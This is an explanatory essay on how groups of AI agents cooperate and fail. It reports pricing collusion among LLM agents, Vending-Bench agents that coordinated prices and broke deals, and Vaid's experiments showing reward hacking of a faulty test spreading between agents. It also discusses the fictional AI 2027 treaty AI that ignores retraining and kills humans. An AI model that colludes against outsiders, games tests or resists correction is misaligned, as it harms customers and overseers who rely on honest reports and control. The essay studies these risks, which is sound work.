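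Other conditions can prevent collusion. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. In this market, most ordinary pricing programs end up charging little more than cost. Language models that saw a full list of past prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and revised their pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Regulators would therefore need to know which model a company uses and how the company deploys it.

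The number of sellers also affects how easily agents collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two agents took an average of 195 rounds to establish lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five agents did not establish it within 1,000 rounds. All the agents used the same fairly small model, so more capable ones might collude more easily. Still, the result is a reason to prefer many competitors to a few, at least where the danger is a secret deal against everyone else.

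In these pricing experiments, agents could signal to each other only through their prices. The testing company Andon Labs lets agents talk in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending machines to make as much money as possible. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under false names. They began to coordinate prices after learning that they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The agents' unreliability protected customers here, but it would endanger a peace agreement.

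Newer models don't consistently collude more or less than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels less than earlier models. But Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that work together can pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with an agent counted again in each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests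 and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check usually labelled as accepted or rejected.

The table shows how often agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, broke the rule.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' record contains only honest work | 4% |
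| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer has judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat, but an audit has reversed the decision | 68% |
| Record contains an unlabelled cheat, and a teammate warns against it | 20% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat, and a teammate warns against it | 82% |

An accepted cheat shows other agents how to cheat and gives them a reason to think the rule doesn't count. The labels made a large difference, so apparent permission mattered. But many agents copied rejected cheats too, presumably because no honest solution could pass the test. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

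Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating could also start without one. In one experiment, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to the instructions, which banned cheating but accidentally encouraged it with a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence.

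To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated, 64 always submitted honest code, and nothing was labelled. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

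The habit of cheating did not always last. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent after seeing an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By contrast, a single accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. But Claude models aren't always safer than GPT models. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

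Vaid's results support Großmann's claim that good behaviour in one agent doesn't guarantee it in a group. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have found a problem rate of 7 per cent, but the rate in a group was more than ten times as high. The results also suggest inexpensive precautions, such as accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and letting agents raise concerns before a decision.

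### Open networks and mixed groups

The largest gathering of AI agents outside the laboratory has been Moltbook, a social network where agents post, comment and vote. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts more than two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all interactions. If agents copy what they see, as they did in Vaid's experiments, a few popular accounts could have a lot of influence.

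But it is hard to tell how much of this behaviour came from the agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found an exposed database with millions of access keys and called Moltbook a network "any human can control". People can also tell their own agents what to post. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what AI agents would do on their own, though it may be a fair guide to networks where nobody can distinguish the agents' behaviour from that of the people behind them.

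Experiments that mix people and machines are more encouraging. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, a few bots that sometimes acted at random helped groups of people coordinate. In another, partners that always cooperated kept cooperation going among people who might otherwise have defected. Huynh and colleagues cite a version of their disaster game in which people who let artificial agents play for them avoided the disaster more often.

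Most of these artificial players followed simple fixed rules. Han and colleagues point out that models of mixed groups usually treat each artificial agent as independent, even though one company or interest group could own many and have them act together. A few bots that can steer people towards cooperation could probably steer them towards other behaviour too.

### From small experiments to the long run

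Experiments now provide evidence that groups of AI agents can overuse shared resources, collude against outsiders and spread misconduct, and none of these failures required superintelligence. There is much less evidence on what would make them permanent. A habit can shape civilisation for long only if it outlasts the conversation, which might happen if it enters a shared memory or the training data of later models. Whether this happens is an important open problem, according to Vaid.

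These experiments also didn't let agents read each other's code and bind themselves to a deal, so researchers haven't observed safe Pareto improvements or commitment races between capable systems in this setting. Vending-Bench agents can earn money, but they can't use it to buy computing power, improve themselves and stop depending on human customers. Gradual disempowerment would require AI systems to do something like this across a whole economy.

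A more basic doubt is whether a language model has any stake in the games it plays. *Same Method, Different Task* argues that an agent without a real payoff can reproduce familiar patterns of cooperation from its training text without the motives that produce them in people. More realistic games would not solve this, because the agent would still have nothing to gain or lose. Huynh and colleagues' results fit the argument, since their models often identified the choice with the higher payoff but didn't take it. A future system with strong goals of its own might behave less kindly in the same situation, or avoid some of the clumsy failures.

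Many of the experiments also used small, cheap models. These may be a good guide to the agents that companies will deploy by the thousand, but they are a weaker guide to a system that negotiates for a government. A sentence in the instructions or a label on a piece of code can reverse a result, so a laboratory finding may not hold in other settings. This sensitivity also gives designers many chances to improve the outcome.

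Han and colleagues list how short experiments relate to long-run change as an open question in the field. They propose experiments that vary the proportion of AI agents in a group, how transparent the agents are and whether the agents act together. The researchers would use the results to calibrate models of how behaviour spreads over many generations.

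## Whether better cooperation would arrive without special effort

Current AI agents often cooperate badly, but later ones might cooperate much better than people do. They might also help people reach agreements with one another. If ordinary progress brought both improvements, many of the failures described so far would become less common without anyone working on them directly.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that cooperation deserved its own research field, because much AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems. It defined the field's purpose as helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes building agents that can negotiate, as well as tools for people, such as translation software and reputation systems.

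### Four capacities

Dafoe and colleagues divide skill at cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate all four with traffic. A self-driving car needs to understand that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it. It needs communication skills to know what a police officer's wave means. Commitment matters when a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind. The driver would let them pass if the drivers behind could credibly promise not to take the space, but they can't. A congestion charge is an institution, and a well-designed one can leave drivers as a whole better off.

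Governments preparing for a pandemic need the same four things: to understand each other well enough to divide the costs fairly, to report outbreaks honestly, to keep their promises to share supplies when a crisis tempts them not to, and to build organisations that coordinate all this. Writing when Covid had already killed millions of people, Dafoe and colleagues blamed poor preparation partly on failures of cooperation.

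Commercial progress will probably improve some of these capacities faster than others. A company can sell an AI that understands people and talks to them well, whatever its competitors do. But a verifiable promise is of little use until other parties' systems can check it, and an institution needs others to join. Developers are therefore in something like a Stag Hunt, in which each might gladly adopt a common standard for verifying agents' promises if the others did, but a company that adopted one alone would pay for it and gain almost nothing.

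### Making agreements cheaper

*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (Ammann, 2026) gives the most hopeful account of what AI could do for cooperation. Ammann is about equally worried that a single actor will get far enough ahead to impose its will on everyone else and that, if nobody dominates, competition will gradually eliminate whatever doesn't help its owner win. To avoid both outcomes, Ammann proposes building coalitions of people and AIs that are so useful to their members, and so hard to attack, that even a very powerful AI would rather join. Ammann assumes that AI will keep improving fairly gradually and that no one will become dominant for at least a few more years.

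Such coalitions would depend on low transaction costs, the economists' term for what people spend on making and enforcing a deal. The parties have to learn the relevant facts, work out what they want, bargain over terms, and check that everyone complies. They won't make a deal if this takes more time, money and effort than the deal is worth.

A noisy factory might have 1,000 households nearby that would each pay $30 for quiet, or $30,000 in total. Quieter equipment would cost $10,000. If negotiating cost $25 per household, the total bill would be $35,000, which is more than the households would pay, so the noise would continue. If AI delegates cut the negotiating cost to $1 per household, the bill would fall to $11,000 and the households would be $19,000 better off in total.

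Easy negotiation doesn't remove every obstacle, though. A household gets the quiet whether or not it pays, so its delegate might claim that the noise doesn't bother the household. A delegate that serves its household faithfully may do this more convincingly than a person would. Each household could instead commit to paying its $11 only if all the others pay. Nobody could then enjoy the quiet for free, but any household could refuse to commit until the others gave it a better deal.

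Wars have even less to do with how difficult it is to negotiate. In Fearon's theory, rational states fight because they keep secrets and can't trust each other's promises, and faster negotiation would solve neither problem. The part of Ammann's proposal that matters most for war is therefore the technology for checking promises, such as tamper-evident sensors, secure chips, and computations whose results an outsider can verify without seeing the private data behind them. Ammann also wants better tools for overseeing AI, because even a well-meaning AI delegate can misunderstand its instructions or be sabotaged.

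Ammann admits that trade tends to favour those who are already rich, but thinks this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 units and Bob with 1, and both double their wealth every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. Even if Alice started a million times richer, he would be only about 20 years behind her. But this doesn't help someone who starts with nothing, since doubling zero leaves zero. The argument also fails for things that can't grow, such as votes or shares of the reachable universe. Once growth ends, Bob still has half as much as Alice and no longer reaches the level she had a year earlier.

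### Why a powerful AI might join

Ammann gives alignment as only one of the reasons an AI stronger than any human would cooperate. Members of the coalition would gain access to trade and resources they couldn't get alone, while attackers would face the coalition's shared defences. The universe also contains so much unclaimed matter and energy that fighting over the Earth might be a waste of effort. And an AI that wanted more power might prefer to gain it through tools and alliances rather than by building a smarter successor, because the successor might not share its goals.

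A commenter on the essay doubted the point about unclaimed resources, because algae spread into contested water even when there is open water elsewhere. Hanson's model of the race to the stars also gives reason for caution, since agents who take everything they can reach will eventually outnumber those who don't.

The plan also needs defence to be reasonably cheap compared with attack. Ammann guesses that it is, but concedes that there may not be much anyone can do if it isn't. Another commenter was less pessimistic, and made an argument credited to the engineer Eric Drexler. If defending against a weapon costs three times as much as the weapon, a group of states can still neutralise 100 units' worth of weapons by spending 300. But a large military build-up looks threatening, so others respond with one of their own. States that could prove their equipment was purely defensive would avoid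 this and could outspend an attacker. This wouldn't work for weapons with no affordable defence, which the commenter thought would need mutual restraint or some central authority.

### Coercion and exclusion

Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents can use skill at cooperation to exclude others, and that some of the abilities it requires are close to those needed for coercion. An agent can use its understanding of others to work out what they fear, its communication skills to deceive them, and its ability to make binding commitments to threaten them. Institutions can protect cartels as well as the public.

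Lower transaction costs can leave a group worse off overall. For example, three parties might share 90 units equally under a rule that lets any two of them outvote the third and take everything. Two who did so would get 45 each instead of 30, before the cost of arranging the pact. If that cost were 20 each, they would end up with 25 each and wouldn't bother. If AI cut it to 5 each, they would end up with 40 each and the third party with nothing. Cooperation between two of the parties would then have reduced the total from 90 to 80.

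The third party might break up the pact by offering one of its members 55. That member has already spent 5 on the old pact and would spend another 5 on the new deal, which leaves 45 instead of 40. Unreliable partners therefore give outsiders some protection, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the minimum price it had proposed in the vending-machine simulation. Better commitment devices would remove that protection. It would help to know who can join a deal as well as how much its members must spend to make it, because people would be at a disadvantage if AIs could verify each other's promises but not those made by people.

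### The treaty in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a fictional deal of this kind. American and Chinese superintelligences negotiate a treaty that prevents a war, then jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Its duty to uphold the treaty takes precedence over "any future orders or retraining attempts".

Whether people benefit depends on which of the scenario's two endings occurs. In the more hopeful one, the American system, Safer-4, is aligned and the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is not. There is no war and humanity flourishes, but China's leaders lose power after their AI turns against them. In the other ending, neither system is aligned. People celebrate the peace, but Consensus-1 later kills nearly all of them because they are in its way.

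A commenter on Ammann's essay saw the treaty as a sign that coordination would be fairly easy once developers had solved alignment. The commenter also described a later variant, Rogue Replication, in which both countries' systems advise their governments to design Consensus-1 together. Consensus-1 takes both governments' aims into account, so the United States doesn't end up controlling the world.

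A story can't show that such a treaty would be easy to reach, because its outcome is invented. It does illustrate that good cooperation among AIs doesn't ensure a good result for people. The AIs avoid a ruinous war in both endings, but the result for people depends on what the AIs want and whom they represent. The story also shows a dilemma in designing any such treaty. Each side can rely on Consensus-1 because nobody can order it to stop, but this also prevents anyone from correcting a mistake in its design.

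### Whether aligned AI would be enough

Many people would accept that AIs could fail to cooperate and still see no need to work on the problem now. If developers succeed at alignment, future systems will understand bargaining far better than today's researchers do. They could warn their users about a dangerous standoff, much as Christiano expects an aligned chief executive to warn the board. They could also invent better ways to negotiate and adopt safe Pareto improvements without prompting. They wouldn't need shared values to do this, because war wastes resources that every side could use. On this view, researchers should concentrate on alignment and leave cooperation to future systems.

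The strongest part of the case that better cooperation would arrive without special effort is that wars are bad for almost everyone who fights them, so aligned AIs and their users would have the same reason to avoid one. The case is weaker on rivalry, because some users want to humiliate a rival or refuse any compromise that looks weak. Their AI can advise against this, but if it overruled them, it would no longer be intent-aligned. Developers could instead build systems that put peace above their users' wishes, but a government might hesitate to buy one, particularly if its rival's system did not put peace first.

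Early design choices could also limit what a wiser system can do later. A superintelligence may understand how two AIs could verify each other's intentions, but be unable to do this with a rival because of how their developers built them. It could redesign itself if it had time, but a devastating war might come first, as Clifton and colleagues warned. A predecessor might also have made threats or demands that the wiser system can't withdraw.

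Bad bargaining habits may also survive, because an AI would use its existing habits and beliefs to decide whether to change those habits. For example, if an AI has learned to reject any offer below 60 per cent and believes that softer agents get exploited, it will see its stubbornness as a strength and build the same trait into its successor. A more intelligent AI might notice the mistake, or it might only find better arguments for the habit.

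Training is unlikely to remove such habits if they cause trouble only in rare, high-stakes disputes. An agent that made a disastrous decision in one out of 1,000 such negotiations would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 tests. Developers also couldn't learn much from experience, because a war between superintelligences might leave no survivors.

The value of working on cooperation now depends on the chance that alignment succeeds, the chance that bargaining then fails disastrously anyway, and the chance that the work would have prevented that failure. Multiplying the three gives the expected reduction in the risk of disaster. If they are 50, 5 and 10 per cent, the reduction is a quarter of a percentage point. If they are 50, 20 and 20 per cent, it is two points, eight times as much. No evidence settles which set of estimates is closer to the truth, and both leave out any good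 the work might do if alignment fails.

### What developers could settle in advance

Present-day developers know less than their successors will, which could make it easier for them to agree. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build the stronger AI. The stronger system can claim 80 units out of 100, leaving 20 for the other, but the negotiation has a 10 per cent chance of failing and leaving both sides with nothing. Each developer can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 units, so both would gain from a binding promise to split the 100 evenly. Once one of them knows that its system is stronger, it can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 and has no reason to accept 50. The best time for a deal is therefore before either side knows who is ahead, although by late 2026 the leading companies already have a fairly good idea of how they compare.

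The developers could build separate but compatible systems, with common methods for verifying promises and settling disputes, or they could build one system together. A joint system seems safer for the world in that it would have no counterpart to fight, but a company might prefer its own system to keep control and protect its trade secrets. A joint system would also concentrate a great deal of power, with the risks of a singleton if its values turned out to be bad.

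Either plan requires developers to take the problem seriously while they are competing for customers. Researchers can help by making developers aware of the problem and preparing agreements they could sign. Researchers can also work on default settings that would be reasonably safe even if developers never thought much about bargaining.

### How an early arrangement could last

A failed negotiation or an unfair treaty affects the long-run future only if later generations can't undo it. A state of affairs is locked in if it is very hard to reverse. Extinction is the clearest case, but a dictatorship, a division of territory, or a rule about which AIs may exist can also become locked in.

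How long an arrangement is likely to last depends on its chance of ending each year. If that chance is 5 per cent, the arrangement lasts 20 years on average and has about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a century. If it is one in 100,000, the arrangement lasts 100,000 years on average and has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a century. Most human institutions are closer to the first example, because rulers die, officials change their minds and rivals grow stronger. This is a good reason to doubt that a bargain struck in the next few decades will matter in the distant future.

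Some human bargains do contain terms that protect them from change. The victors of the Second World War gave five countries permanent seats and a veto on the United Nations Security Council, and any change to the Charter needs the consent of all five. Those seats still exist eight decades later, although the balance of power has changed considerably. AI could make this kind of protection much stronger. An AI that enforced a treaty could keep its goals stable for far longer than any government and monitor far more of the world than any police force. The order in Consensus-1 to ignore retraining is meant to bring the chance of reversal as close to zero as possible.

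Reliance on AI could have the same effect without any treaty. If millions of agents ran the power supply, food deliveries and payments, people might be unable to switch them off even after discovering a serious fault. Each year of dependence would make the arrangement harder to leave, even though nobody had chosen to make it permanent.

Lock-in is sometimes desirable, as with a permanent ban on slavery or a lasting peace, and a promise that anyone can cancel gives little security. But it is dangerous to make an arrangement permanent before people know whether it is good. A treaty could expire after 30 years unless the parties renewed it, but a country that expected to be weaker by then would have reason to fear the expiry. This is the commitment problem again, so the parties may have to give up some security to keep the ability to correct their mistakes.

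### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey to compare these dangers with other risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey began with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

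The experts judged 24 kinds of risk up to 2030, though they mostly rated only those they knew about. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They gave estimates for a business-as-usual future and for one in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

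| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with the two highest-rated risks. Concentration of power and competitive dynamics correspond roughly to Ammann's two fears, and the margins of error for their estimates overlap too much to justify worrying about one more than the other. However, the experts thought moderate efforts would reduce the danger from racing by more than half but do less about concentrated power.

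The survey listed "multi-agent risks", which include conflict, collusion and cascading failures among AI agents, as a separate category, and 109 of the experts said they had relevant knowledge. This category was not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often named as a top concern. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it.

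One expert thought interaction between agents mainly makes other risks worse. Some of its danger may therefore appear under headings such as cyberattacks, which could partly explain the lower ranking. Another compared releasing millions of agents to releasing an invasive species, because people might come to depend on the agents too heavily to remove them. A third worried less about a sudden takeover by one system than about many capable AIs cooperating successfully, and faster than people could follow.

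These figures are poor estimates of how often catastrophes will occur. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, though they used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The survey also covered only five years and counted large financial losses, most of which would not affect the long-run future. The survey is better evidence that specialists take competition seriously than of how likely competition is to ruin civilisation.

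### What developers and governments are doing

Efforts to manage AI risks have so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments by the leading developers and laws aimed at those companies. Both tend to treat each developer's systems separately, and SIPRI found no framework that requires developers to find out how their agents behave with other companies' agents. American stock exchanges, by contrast, share rules for pausing trading, which regulators extended to single stocks soon after the 2010 flash crash.

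Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action will be enough. A company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. They cite two examples of self-regulation that may fail. Time magazine reported in 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its main safety pledge, and an analysis found that OpenAI's safety framework didn't guarantee any particular precautions. The experts in their survey placed most of the responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, but judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable.

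MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey's results, recommends enforceable rules such as liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements. It adds that most legislation applies within one country, while some of the most serious risks cross borders. A national law that makes a company pay for harm its agents cause at home can't make two rival governments build systems that can trust each other.

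The Cooperative AI Foundation wants safety research to cover groups of agents as well as single systems, and wants governance to involve many different parties. It also expects difficult questions about collective responsibility. If agents from five companies cause a disaster together, and each did what its maker intended, it isn't obvious which company should pay. The experts in the Delphi study disagreed about whether firms that provide computing power and data should be responsible for harm from interacting agents. Saeri and colleagues regard this as a disagreement about who ought to be liable, which more data won't settle.

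As a modest first step, one expert suggested pressing the companies that carry messages between agents and outside services to require proof of identity for every sensitive request. This would make it easier to trace harmful actions and to give agents reputations worth protecting. But an agent with a verified identity can still break a promise, and nobody yet requires developers to make their agents' promises checkable.
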